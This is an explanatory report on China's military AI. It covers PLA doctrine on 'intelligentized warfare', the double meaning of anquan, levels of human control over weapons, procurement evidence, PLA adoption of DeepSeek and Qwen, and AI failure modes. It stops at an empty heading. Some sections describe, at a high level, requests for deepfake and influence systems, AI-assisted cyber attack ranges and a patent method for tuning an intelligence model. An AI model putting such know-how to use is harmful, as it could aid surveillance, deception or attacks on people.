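# Military AI and Safety in China's Strategic Competition with Other States

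## What do "intelligentized warfare" and "AI safety" mean in China?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, takes its orders from the Chinese Communist Party. The party's leader, Xi Jinping, chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA. Since 2017 Xi has pressed the PLA to prepare for "intelligentized warfare" (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*), the PLA's term for war in which artificial intelligence (AI) is central to sensing, deciding and fighting. Since then, Chinese regulators, standards bodies and diplomats have also written a good deal about "AI safety". Both phrases are translations, and their Chinese meanings differ somewhat from what an English reader would expect.

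### Three stages of modernization

Chinese planners describe the PLA's modernization as moving through mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, defined these terms for a US congressional commission. Mechanization means fielding modern platforms and equipment. Informatization means linking them to networks such as satellite navigation. Intelligentization means building AI, big data, quantum computing and other new technologies into the force.

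An artillery battery can illustrate all three. A mechanized battery has guns that move on tracks, but its crews still get their targets by voice radio. In an informatized battery, a drone sends a target's coordinates straight to the guns' computers. In an intelligentized one, software searches images from many drones, ranks the vehicles it finds and proposes which gun should fire at each one. Stokes cited an April 2023 news report that the PLA had tested a similar system, which used AI for artillery targeting, but one test doesn't show that ordinary batteries have it.

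The terms are loose even in Chinese. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a survey of 52 Chinese press articles for the American research organisation CNA, found that "military intelligentization" tends to cover any military use of AI, while "intelligent warfare" tends to mean its use in combat. Chinese authors also disagree about how new intelligentization is. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida), a study from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, compares three views. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University likened AI to gunpowder and the steam engine, inventions that remade armies. Wang Li, who works for a state-owned defence electronics group, treated intelligentization as a continuation of informatization. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering took a middle position, calling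 AI a branch of information technology that might still change war as much as nuclear weapons did, depending on how far the technology gets.

Intelligentization, the third stage, became policy gradually. China's 2015 defence white paper described war as evolving towards informatization, but not beyond it. On 18 October 2017 Xi told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", but the July 2019 white paper still placed intelligentized warfare only "on the horizon". *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* (2020), an issue of Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, describes how the formal change came in 2020. Xi raised intelligentization at a Politburo study session in July. On 3 November the Party published its proposal for the 2021–25 five-year plan, which included the "integrated development" of all three stages. On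 26 November the defence ministry declared mechanization "basically accomplished".

That declaration deserves some suspicion. Xi had set deadlines of 2020 for basically achieving mechanization, 2035 for a modernized military, and mid-century for a "world-class" one, as Wuthnow (2020) explained in testimony to the same US commission. The 2019 white paper still described mechanization as unfinished. On 8 November 2020, less than three weeks before the announcement, Wu Zhizhong of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that mechanized and informatized development was "not sufficient".

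Integrated development means the PLA starts each stage without waiting to finish the one before it. Xu Qiliang, then a vice-chairman of the CMC, described mechanization as the base, informatization as the leading element and intelligentization as the direction. According to an article in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, networks had produced more data than people could turn into useful information, and AI might remove this bottleneck. Wu also saw a competitive reason for intelligentization, because he thought China's technological gap was smaller in this military revolution than in the earlier ones that Western states had led.

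Xi returned to the subject in his report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, promising to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" (Beijing Municipal Government, 2022). The word "intelligentization" does not appear in the military section of the official English text, because the translators rendered the third stage as "the application of smart technologies". Official translations often lose such distinctions. The translation manager at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought the state news agency's English version of a later Party document lost so much nuance that the centre made its own translation, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*.

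That later document, which the Central Committee adopted on 23 October 2025, set the priorities for the current five-year plan, covering 2026 to 2030. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026) reports that China's parliament adopted the detailed outline at the end of its 5–12 March 2026 session. In EUCLERA's English version, *15th Five Year Plan 2026 2030*, the leadership pledges to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities" and to use data to build "an intelligent military system". The two defence chapters discuss the Party's control over the army, but not the testing of AI weapons or human control over them.

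On 10 March 2026, a PLA spokesman included intelligentization among the stated purposes of defence spending for the first time, according to the *Global Times* report *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读* (Guo, 2026). The military commentator Zhang Junshe told the newspaper that the PLA's intelligentization had only just begun. Wu had used almost the same words in November 2020. Either the PLA has moved slowly or the phrase has become a conventional way to sound modest, but two commentators' remarks are not enough evidence to tell which.

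### Who decides

Very few people hold authority over all this. The five-year plan repeats the rule that ultimate responsibility for the armed forces rests with the CMC's chairman, Xi Jinping. By late October 2026, purges had cut the seven-member commission to Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, as Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reported when the Party promoted Zhang to its Politburo. Zhang made his name investigating corruption and disloyalty among officers. There may be nobody at that level who would now tell Xi that an AI system was not ready, though outsiders cannot observe those conversations.

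Below the commission, the PLA's academies develop military theory. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's main think tank, and the National Defense University trains its senior officers. Researchers at both write much of what foreigners read about intelligentized warfare. They give advice and argue with one another, but they do not buy weapons. Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, noted that new regulations on military theory, which took effect on 1 March 2026, include measures of how much a theory adds to combat effectiveness. Tang read the repeated calls for better theory as a sign that leaders remain dissatisfied with the theory being produced.

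State-owned defence groups build most of China's military hardware, but the country's AI talent is mostly in civilian companies and universities. China's policy for drawing on that talent is military-civil fusion. Under this policy, "spin-on" brings civilian technology into the armed forces, and "spin-off" releases military technology for civilian use. Xi set up a Party commission for military-civil fusion in 2017. The policy is easy to miss in the current plan because it appears under the heading "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities".

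Tang's evidence suggests that military-civil fusion has progressed haltingly, although foreign accounts sometimes treat it as complete and any Chinese AI firm as a branch of the PLA. The military's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, warned in 2019 that civilian participation was slow and, in some regions, stalling. In 2025 officials were still simplifying the certificates that firms need for military work. The 2026 plan has new "green channels" to speed selected civilian technologies into service, which suggests that the ordinary route does not work well. Stokes also called the policy's scope ambiguous in practice. The policy therefore shows that the state wants access to a company's technology, but establishing that the PLA uses that company's models requires a contract or an observation of them in use.

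### One word for safety and security

The Chinese term for "AI safety" is *rengong zhineng anquan*, and *anquan* means both safety and security. English distinguishes the safety of a car's brakes from the security of its locks. In a study of Chinese thinking on catastrophic AI risk, Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that only context separates the two meanings in Chinese, which often makes discussions of extreme risk unclear.

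A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may therefore concern any of several dangers. One is unreliability, as when the software that guides a drone mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. Another is foreign attack, such as an enemy corrupting the data used to train that software. A civilian regulator may worry about threats to social order, such as a chatbot that spreads rumours or helps swindlers. The danger may also be to the Party's rule, if the chatbot gives answers about the leadership that the censors forbid.

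The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025, covers risks including misuse and loss of control. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated it as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) focused on political control. Using standards issued in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, as its example, it argued that the Party's political goals shape official ideas of AI safety so deeply that parts of them are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The two judgements are compatible because a state can use the same word for keeping AI under human control and for keeping it politically loyal.

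In military texts, the security sense of *anquan* usually comes first. The Party's 2025 sentence on speeding up intelligentization ends with the aim of defending China's "sovereignty, security [*anquan*] and development interests". The same word appears as "Safety" in the English title of the AI framework. Safety and security can even conflict. An officer who circulates a drone's failure rate helps safety, but in a secretive army he may be breaching security.

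### Where the human stands

"Human control" is as ambiguous as *anquan*. Suppose, for example, that a PLA drone is searching a coastline for a mobile missile launcher.

In the mildest case, the drone carries only cameras. Software at a command post analyses its images, marks one vehicle as a probable launcher and suggests a strike, and an officer decides how to respond. This software is a decision-support system, which analyses information and proposes assessments, targets or plans but does not fire weapons.

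If the drone is armed, it can operate under three levels of human control. With a human *in the loop*, it finds the launcher but attacks only if an officer approves. With a human *on the loop*, it finds and attacks the launcher by itself, while an officer watches and can call off the attack. With the human *out of the loop*, the officer chooses the area and the type of target before launch, and nobody intervenes after that. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The drone meets that definition in the last two cases, since an officer on the loop can veto the attack but doesn't have to do anything for it to go ahead.

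If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that needs human approval to fire can't attack, but one that a human only supervises may operate unsupervised unless its designers made it hold fire when the signal drops.

PLA authors have their own scales of autonomy. The *PLA Daily* article that *Pekingnology* translated in 2020 foresaw uncrewed vehicles progressing gradually through five modes: direct human operation, human assistance, human authorization, full autonomy and machine self-adaptation. Human authorization corresponds roughly to a human in the loop. "Full autonomy" could describe a drone with or without a human supervisor.

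The level of command also affects how much control Chinese military writers would leave to people. In a 2019 article summarised by Iida, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences divided command into three levels. At the strategic level, they wanted people to keep the final decision, including when to start and end combat and how to control weapons that can cause mass casualties. At the campaign level, commanders could hand part of the planning and target selection to AI. At the tactical level, they expected AI to take a central role and gain the authority to choose targets and permit attacks, because people react too slowly. They made exceptions for politically sensitive cases and complex environments. Most writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample held similar views, though a minority expected machines to replace people altogether eventually. A Chinese officer can therefore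 sincerely insist that humans must control war and still want a drone to fire on its own.

### What counts as evidence

How to read a claim therefore depends on the kind of document it comes from. Official policy, such as congress reports, five-year plans and white papers, is the best source for what China's leaders want, because these texts bind subordinates and pass through many hands before publication. They are almost worthless as evidence of what the PLA possesses. Tang observed that every five-year plan contains goals that the state does not fully meet in the period, and that a goal repeated in plan after plan suggests past failure.

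Commentary in *PLA Daily* is the next best guide to intentions, though a much weaker one. Three-quarters of the articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample came from outlets with ties to the PLA, yet they warned that the ideas might not be official policy. They found so much disagreement that they doubted whether the PLA had settled what intelligent warfare was. Such an article can prove that officers are allowed to publish an idea. Journal articles by engineers and scholars are weaker still as evidence of intentions, but a technical paper can show that a particular laboratory has worked on a particular problem. Good results in a simulation do not show that a weapon is close to being fielded.

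Procurement notices are better evidence of what the PLA actually has. Stokes recounted that researchers at CSET examined 343 PLA equipment contracts and found AI purchases in seven areas, including autonomous vehicles, target recognition, logistics, and command and control. A contract shows that a military buyer was ready to pay for a product, but not that the supplier delivered it, that it worked, or that a unit trained with it. The most secret purchases presumably never appear on a public website.

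Foreign intelligence assessments may be the strongest evidence of deployment, because agencies can draw on intercepts and agents as well as published material. They are also the hardest to check, because readers see the conclusions without the proof, and a defence ministry that describes a rival's progress is often seeking funding at the same time. Some assessments describe effort rather than deployment. In 2023, for example, the US Department of Defense described the PLA as "pursuing greater autonomy" for its uncrewed vehicles. Software is difficult to assess even with good intelligence, because a satellite photograph of a drone doesn't show whether it is set to wait for permission to fire.

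## Which military AI systems is China building, and how far has it got?

The PLA is trying out AI in almost every kind of military work, from translating documents to steering drones, but there is little public evidence that ordinary units rely on it. A system is *research* while it exists only in a paper, patent or laboratory. It is *requested* once a unit advertises for it, and *purchased* once a supplier wins the contract or reports a sale. It is *exercised* when troops use it in a drill, and *fielded* only when ordinary units have it and routinely train with it.

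Most of what outsiders know about the early stages comes from notices that the PLA publishes to attract suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of contracts that the PLA awarded in the same period. Both CSET papers define "AI-related" broadly enough to include robots and data storage.

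The 2,090 award notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract. That might pay for a prototype, but not for equipping an army. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, and many of the projects had to be finished within three to six months. The PLA seems to be buying many cheap experiments and expecting some to fail. Award notices for May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

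The suppliers are more varied than *PLA Daily*'s 2019 complaints about slow civilian participation imply. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. But state-owned groups and defence-linked institutes still made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion had made the suppliers more varied.

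### Intelligence and surveillance

Software can sharpen a hazy satellite image of the sea, pick out shapes that look like ships, and identify each one by checking it against radar returns and radio signals. It can then follow a ship from one satellite pass to the next. Probasco and colleagues found requests for each of these steps, on land, at sea and in orbit.

Many of the maritime requests concerned submarines, where the United States has an advantage. To detect a submarine, software needs a model of the ocean without one. PLA units therefore requested models of background noise, salinity and water temperature, along with algorithms that classify sonar echoes, though the requests don't show that any of these were built. Oceanographers and fishing fleets use the same kind of data, and the study assumed a military purpose mainly because the PLA was the customer.

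The PLA has probably gone as far as buying a few intelligence tools. In November 2024, a likely PLA body sought a system that would use generative AI to scan the internet for early signs of infectious disease. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, reports that the Beijing firm Zhongke Wenge came first in the bidding a month later. Another company, TRS, says it has supplied a model for analysing public information to the PLA's National Defense University and "multiple defense departments", though it has an interest in advertising its customers. Among hundreds of procurement records that mentioned generative AI, Haver found three that probably concerned intelligence work and fifteen more that might have.

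Private Chinese firms also track US forces and publish the results. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* describes how MizarVision, a Hangzhou company, drew attention during the 2026 war in Iran. The company combines satellite images with the position signals that aircraft and ships broadcast, and uses AI to count and identify equipment at US bases. Before the war, images credited to the firm showed two US carrier groups in transit and the types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. MizarVision isn't part of the PLA, but it holds a certificate that military suppliers need.

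A second Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, claimed to have followed more than 100 US warships. It also released, and later deleted, what it said was a recording of communications between two American B-2 stealth bombers. US officials doubted that Chinese companies could break into such communications, and they disagreed about whether the firms' tools posed a real threat. There is reason to doubt the marketing, since MizarVision says it saw the American build-up before the operation to capture Venezuela's president "months in advance", yet analysts told the newspaper that the operation took Beijing by surprise. Even so, current AI can easily count aircraft on a runway from commercial images, and a navy that wants to hide its ships has to allow for this.

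### Command: from single weapons to a "battle brain"

The simplest military AI does one job inside one weapon. A missile's guidance system, for example, may use AI to distinguish a ship from the clutter around it. Command software has a harder task because it must combine data from many sensors and then suggest actions for many weapons.

Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* reports that the PLA has used the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state-owned arms company Norinco, in an exercise. The system sends out drones and builds a model of the battlefield from their data. It then tracks targets, plans the attack, distributes firing information and carries out follow-up strikes. According to a video at Norinco's stand at the 2024 Zhuhai air show, the software did almost all of this without human help, and a human stayed in the loop only to give the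 order to fire. This description of the system's autonomy warrants caution because it comes from the company selling it.

PLA units have also requested larger systems, though the requests don't show that any were built. Probasco and colleagues found one request for software that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another for software that would automatically match intelligence from different sources by location. At the strategic level, the PLA wanted tools that read news, social media and business data to forecast unrest or political tension, and at least one that would help commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events".

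The Information Support Force, a new branch of the PLA, is responsible for connecting such tools. It is building what the PLA calls a "network information system", which pools data from many units so that one unit can find a target and pass it to whichever other unit is best placed to strike it. This is more ambitious than putting AI in a missile, but people still run the campaign.

The "battle brain", an AI system for battlefield command, is still at the research stage. According to *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025), a chapter by an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, the AI already visible in the PLA is in areas such as uncrewed vehicles. PLA researchers regard AI-enabled command as the next development and as central to intelligentized warfare, but they think it is a long way off. Such a system would presumably take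 in reports from all the services, predict what the enemy was about to do and recommend how to fight the whole battle. It would need examples to learn from, and the PLA has little experience of war, so simulated battles are meant to both train officers and produce data for the system. Untrustworthy data and unreliable software remain obstacles.

Chinese leaders doubt the judgement of their own officers, and Probasco and colleagues believe this makes AI decision-support systems especially attractive to them. Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists at high rank, the leadership might even turn to AI command to bypass disloyal commanders. This is plausible given how many generals Xi has purged. Such distrust is also hard to reconcile with PLA authors' assurances that people will keep making the important decisions, because a leader who adopts AI out of distrust for his officers has less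 reason to value their power to overrule it.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and other language models

Large language models have given the PLA a quicker way to experiment. These programs are trained on huge amounts of text and can summarise, translate, answer questions and write computer code. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, lets anyone download its models and run them on their own machines. An army can therefore run one on a closed network without sending secrets to the company.

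The PLA took up DeepSeek quickly. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the earliest military procurement document Haver found that mentions the company dates from February. By late May, PLA and defence-industry records contained more than 150 references to DeepSeek, though several could come from the same document. An October 2025 Reuters review of research papers, patents and tenders gave a much lower figure because it counted only the PLA tenders Reuters had seen that year. A dozen of those referred to DeepSeek and only one to Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

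Many of the units' requests involved office work. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, answer questions and draft documents, as well as analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests come closer to combat, including one for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. In January 2026 the military sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, as summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

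In a patent application, the Academy of Military Sciences discussed using Qwen, among other models, in a tool that writes Chinese briefings from English websites. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware made between 2023 and 2026, but could not say how much of it the PLA had obtained.

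A civilian model needs further training before it is much use to an intelligence officer. One patent that Haver translated shows how a research academy belonging to Norinco planned to do this. It filed the application in October 2024 and received the patent in May 2025. The method begins with ChatGLM, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu and Tsinghua University:

1. Engineers collect material from public sources, informants, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons.
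2. They sort it into nine datasets, covering subjects such as intelligence reports and tactics.
3. From these they build a set of example questions and answers, which military specialists filter and correct, and use it to adjust the model.
4. A separate store of current intelligence feeds the model fresh information, because its training will always be out of date.
5. Users fill in a template that tells the model what role to play, what to do, what the situation is, which data to use and what kind of answer to give.

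One template casts the user as a commander and asks for a plan of action. The inventors said the model could support every stage of intelligence work, but a patent only has to describe an invention, so this one counts as research. DataExa, a contractor that lists several branches of the PLA among its clients, says its "Tianji" model serves more than 70 military purposes.

Chinese military researchers have also used American models to train their own. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) draws on more than 80 papers and patents, most of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Many used distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a more powerful one. Researchers at PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing, wanted help with sensitive source code but considered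 outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was an old model by then, so the unit's paper shows what the researchers found useful, but not that they had matched the best American systems.

The House committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the military and the company, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

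Simple arithmetic shows that some of the performance claims are implausible. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. To finish in 48 hours, human planners would have to assess a scenario about every 17 seconds, which no staff could do with any care. The system may well be fast, but its speed does not show whether its assessments were any good.

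### Uncrewed vehicles and swarms

Each drone in a swarm must work out where it is, recognise what its camera sees, and share this with the others, so that they can divide up the targets and fill the gap if one crashes. The more of this the drones can do among themselves, the less they depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

About two dozen of the tenders and patents in the Reuters review involved drones that recognise and track targets, or fly in formation with little human help. Beihang University in Beijing, known for its military aviation research, is researching how DeepSeek could improve a drone swarm's decisions when it hunts small drones and light aircraft, and filed a patent on this in 2025.

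The vehicles are further along than the software for making them cooperate. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. In November 2024 the PLA advertised for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them. State media have published pictures of armed robot dogs, made by the Chinese company Unitree, in military drills, but the pictures cannot show how much the dogs did without an operator.

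At the September 2025 military parade in Beijing, uncrewed vehicles got more attention than tanks. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* mentions ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. A parade proves that the hardware exists, at least in small numbers, but not that an aircraft can keep formation with a fighter in bad weather while someone jams its signals.

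### Cyber operations

Someone attacking a computer network has to map it, find and exploit a weakness, and then move from the first machine to more valuable ones. A language model that writes code can speed up each step. A defender can use similar software to spot unusual traffic and suggest a response.

The clearest Chinese example is a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel rehearse attack and defence. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a military unit in Anhui Province advertised in March 2025 for a range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cited a notice of 10 July that used the same two phrases, so it may concern the same project. The range counts only as a requested system, and the committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

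Most of the other requests were defensive, though the line between defensive and offensive work is blurred. Probasco and colleagues describe one platform that would set traps for intruders, watch how they behave and trace them to their source. Another project would use AI to test encryption methods, apparently including MISTY1, a standard the Japanese government used until 2013. They suspected the PLA might want to read old intercepted messages as well as protect its own communications. China conducts advanced cyber operations, but the procurement notices don't show how much AI contributes to them.

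### Influence operations

PLA theorists call people's emotions, beliefs and reasoning the "cognitive domain". Operations in this domain aim to weaken an enemy's morale or mislead its leaders, if possible without fighting. AI can study what a group fears or believes, write messages to suit it, and measure how it reacts.

One request in the Probasco and colleagues collection was for an "intelligent deepfake system". The system would gather video, sound, pictures and text in at least ten languages and sort them into a searchable library. An operator could then take a face from the library and put it on someone in another video, or generate a new scene with speech. Other units asked for tools to detect such fakes. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, so Chinese citizens might be among the targets. A separate document paired such equipment with translation loudspeakers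 and drones that broadcast announcements. McFaul and Bresnick later found a request to use DeepSeek with "psychological attack" systems, but this and the other items remain requests.

China-linked groups already use AI in influence work, but the PLA's part in it is unclear because a group can have links to China without belonging to the military. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported on documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that describe false online personas aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. The personas would adapt to the people they talked to instead of repeating slogans. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) cites evidence from OpenAI, Meta and the research firm Graphika that China-linked groups use generative AI to write propaganda, collect data and draft internal reports.

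### Training and logistics

In a war game, AI can play the enemy, change tactics when the human side does, and repeat the battle as often as trainers like. The PLA has a system called "War Skull" for this. Its second version, launched in 2020, uses interchangeable strategies to imitate different opponents. Defense One notes doubts about how well it applies to the messier situations of real combat. The PLA has clearly taken War Skull beyond a patent, but there is no public record of how many units train with it. Language models could also write training scenarios, which now takes a lot of staff time.

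Logistics software forecasts what units will use, compares that with stocks, and plans deliveries. Chinese buyers have awarded contracts in this area, but individual systems are poorly documented. One example is in medicine, where the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group cited in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, found that DeepSeek had become part of the PLA's effort to modernize its healthcare system. This suggests at least an early stage of adoption. Introducing AI is also less risky in a hospital than in a missile brigade, because a doctor usually has time to check the answer.

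### How much is in service?

China's leaders want to develop military AI faster. On 30 July 2026 Xi led a Politburo study session on military modernization. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the network information system, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He also asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions and better supervision of major projects. The new five-year plan had already promised an intelligent military system. The word "gradually" suggests that Xi does not think the PLA has one yet, and his request for rigorous testing suggests that he is not satisfied with its weapons programmes.

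American assessments rate China highly, but mostly for AI in general. The US intelligence community's annual threat assessment, published on 18 March 2026, called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and judged that it aims to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. The US Defense Department describes the PLA's "core operational concept" as "multi-domain precision warfare", in which AI helps to find and strike the weak points of an enemy's forces. This concept describes how the PLA means to fight, and China's strong civilian AI industry is a resource it could draw on, but neither shows what the PLA has fielded. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in models gives the United States little military advantage because armed forces take years to absorb AI, but that delay applies to the PLA as well.

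McFaul and Bresnick say their evidence leaves "little doubt" that the PLA is moving quickly to develop and deploy AI, but they concede in the same article that it does not support comprehensive claims about adoption. Their first claim is convincing for development, where thousands of notices support it, but the evidence for deployment is much weaker. Nouwens concluded that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far AI has spread through the PLA. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, found a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and the inflated expectations of what it can deploy. It also argued that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut that makes up for missing combat experience.

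CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many of their Chinese authors feared the PLA was behind the US military in fielding AI. Those articles predate ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so they are poor evidence of where the PLA stands in 2026.

The Norinco strike system and the armed robot dogs are the combat systems with the best public evidence of use by Chinese troops, and that evidence comes from drills. Open sources don't establish that AI chooses targets in ordinary PLA units, but they can't rule it out either, because public notices leave out secret work. The analysts' conclusions are also hard for outsiders to check. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the team withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

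The evidence also goes out of date quickly. A prototype ordered in December 2024 with a six-month deadline would have been due by mid-2025, and by late 2026 the PLA could have bought hundreds of copies or abandoned it. The largest collection of requests ends in December 2024, so it includes none made after DeepSeek released R1 the following month.

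## How can military AI fail, and which failures worry Chinese officers?

Most modern AI learns from examples, which causes many of its weaknesses. To build software that finds missile launchers, engineers feed it thousands of images in which people have marked the launchers. The software adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers match the marks. Because nobody writes a rule for what a launcher looks like, even the engineers don't know exactly which features of an image the software relies on.

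Chinese military authors discuss such weaknesses in print, and two researchers have studied their work systematically. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found that 132 discussed military AI. Forty dealt with its use in decision-making, 27 with uncrewed weapons, 14 with the cognitive domain and 10 with following events on the battlefield. He gives no such counts for articles on the dangers, only "many" or "some", so his study shows which worries the newspaper will print but not how common each one is. He also wrongly says that the 2017 Party Congress did not mention intelligentization, but the error doesn't affect his reading of the 2023 articles.

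CSET's 2024 review of Chinese defence journals covers an earlier period, 2020 to 2022. Its author, Sam Bresnick, searched a Chinese academic database for articles that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He read 130 of them and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry staff 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the rest did not name the author's employer. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick inferred weaknesses from recommendations. If an author wrote that China should build better sensors, he took it as evidence that the existing ones were poor. This is a reasonable way to read cautious writers, but it probably makes the list of weaknesses longer.

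### Too little data from real fighting

The PLA has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has no modern combat records to train its software on. Several authors in CSET's sample considered this a serious handicap. Exercises produce some data, but they are smaller and less intense than a war, and software trained on them may behave differently in combat. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy also wrote that some military data exists only on paper, where it picks up errors and other units can't use it for training.

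Even a war would not solve this quickly. Training images need correct labels, and during a battle it is hard to tell whether a burning truck was a launcher or a decoy. *PLA Daily* writers pointed out, in articles that Takagi read, that reconnaissance data and intercepted signals arrive in huge quantities but without labels. Enemy camouflage also mixes false data with true.

The complaint about scarce data, made in journals from 2020 to 2022, also appears in more recent articles. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 journal and press articles from January 2024 to July 2025 for RAND, an American research organisation, and found it especially in work on undersea operations and air combat. PLA researchers proposed to collect more data, to design algorithms that need fewer examples, and to fill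 the gaps with artificial data. Artificial data has an obvious weakness, because a simulated American fleet manoeuvres the way its Chinese programmers think a real one would.

*PLA Daily* has also written more about data. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, ran keyword searches on more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles that linked AI to the supply or quality of data rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and another 71 appeared in the first half of 2026. Articles that mentioned AI at all increased much more slowly, from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025.

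Officers who have watched their superiors disappear in Xi's purges have a motive to report that their units are ready and their exercises went well, and command software trained on those reports would learn from false data. The CMC's own disciplinary regulations of late 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Yet Lim found no article in the newspaper that connected false reporting under political pressure with the data for military AI. Lim acknowledges that this may mean only that no editor would print one, since the newspaper belongs to the CMC. False reports would also do the most damage to software that depends on human reports, such as a tool that estimates readiness, and would not affect the images from a drone's camera.

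### Unfamiliar conditions

If every training image of a launcher came from one dry exercise ground, the software may learn to associate launchers with pale soil. It would then score well on more images from that ground but miss a launcher on a wet, wooded coast. It may also attach a high confidence score to its wrong answer, since such software can do this even when an image resembles nothing in its training. Writers in *PLA Daily* refer to a trap of "high score, low ability", according to Lim, and have warned that a model with skewed training data may direct fire at secondary targets.

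Better sensors would make the images clearer, but the writers in CSET's sample considered China's underwater sensors inadequate and doubted that existing equipment could reliably tell warships from civilian ships in crowded waters. The vice-chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry alliance wrote that China produces many kinds of sensors, but that their quality is well below that of the best foreign makers. Some writers would rather compensate for lower quality by deploying large numbers of sensors across the sea and in orbit.

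A good image also has to reach the software in time. Drone video takes up a lot of radio capacity, and some authors complained that it was often "impossible" to move data from the machine that collected it to a processing centre in real time. Long-distance links barely work under water. Some authors recognised that more autonomy would get round the problem, but it would also leave the vehicle to deal with unfamiliar conditions by itself.

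### An enemy who studies the software

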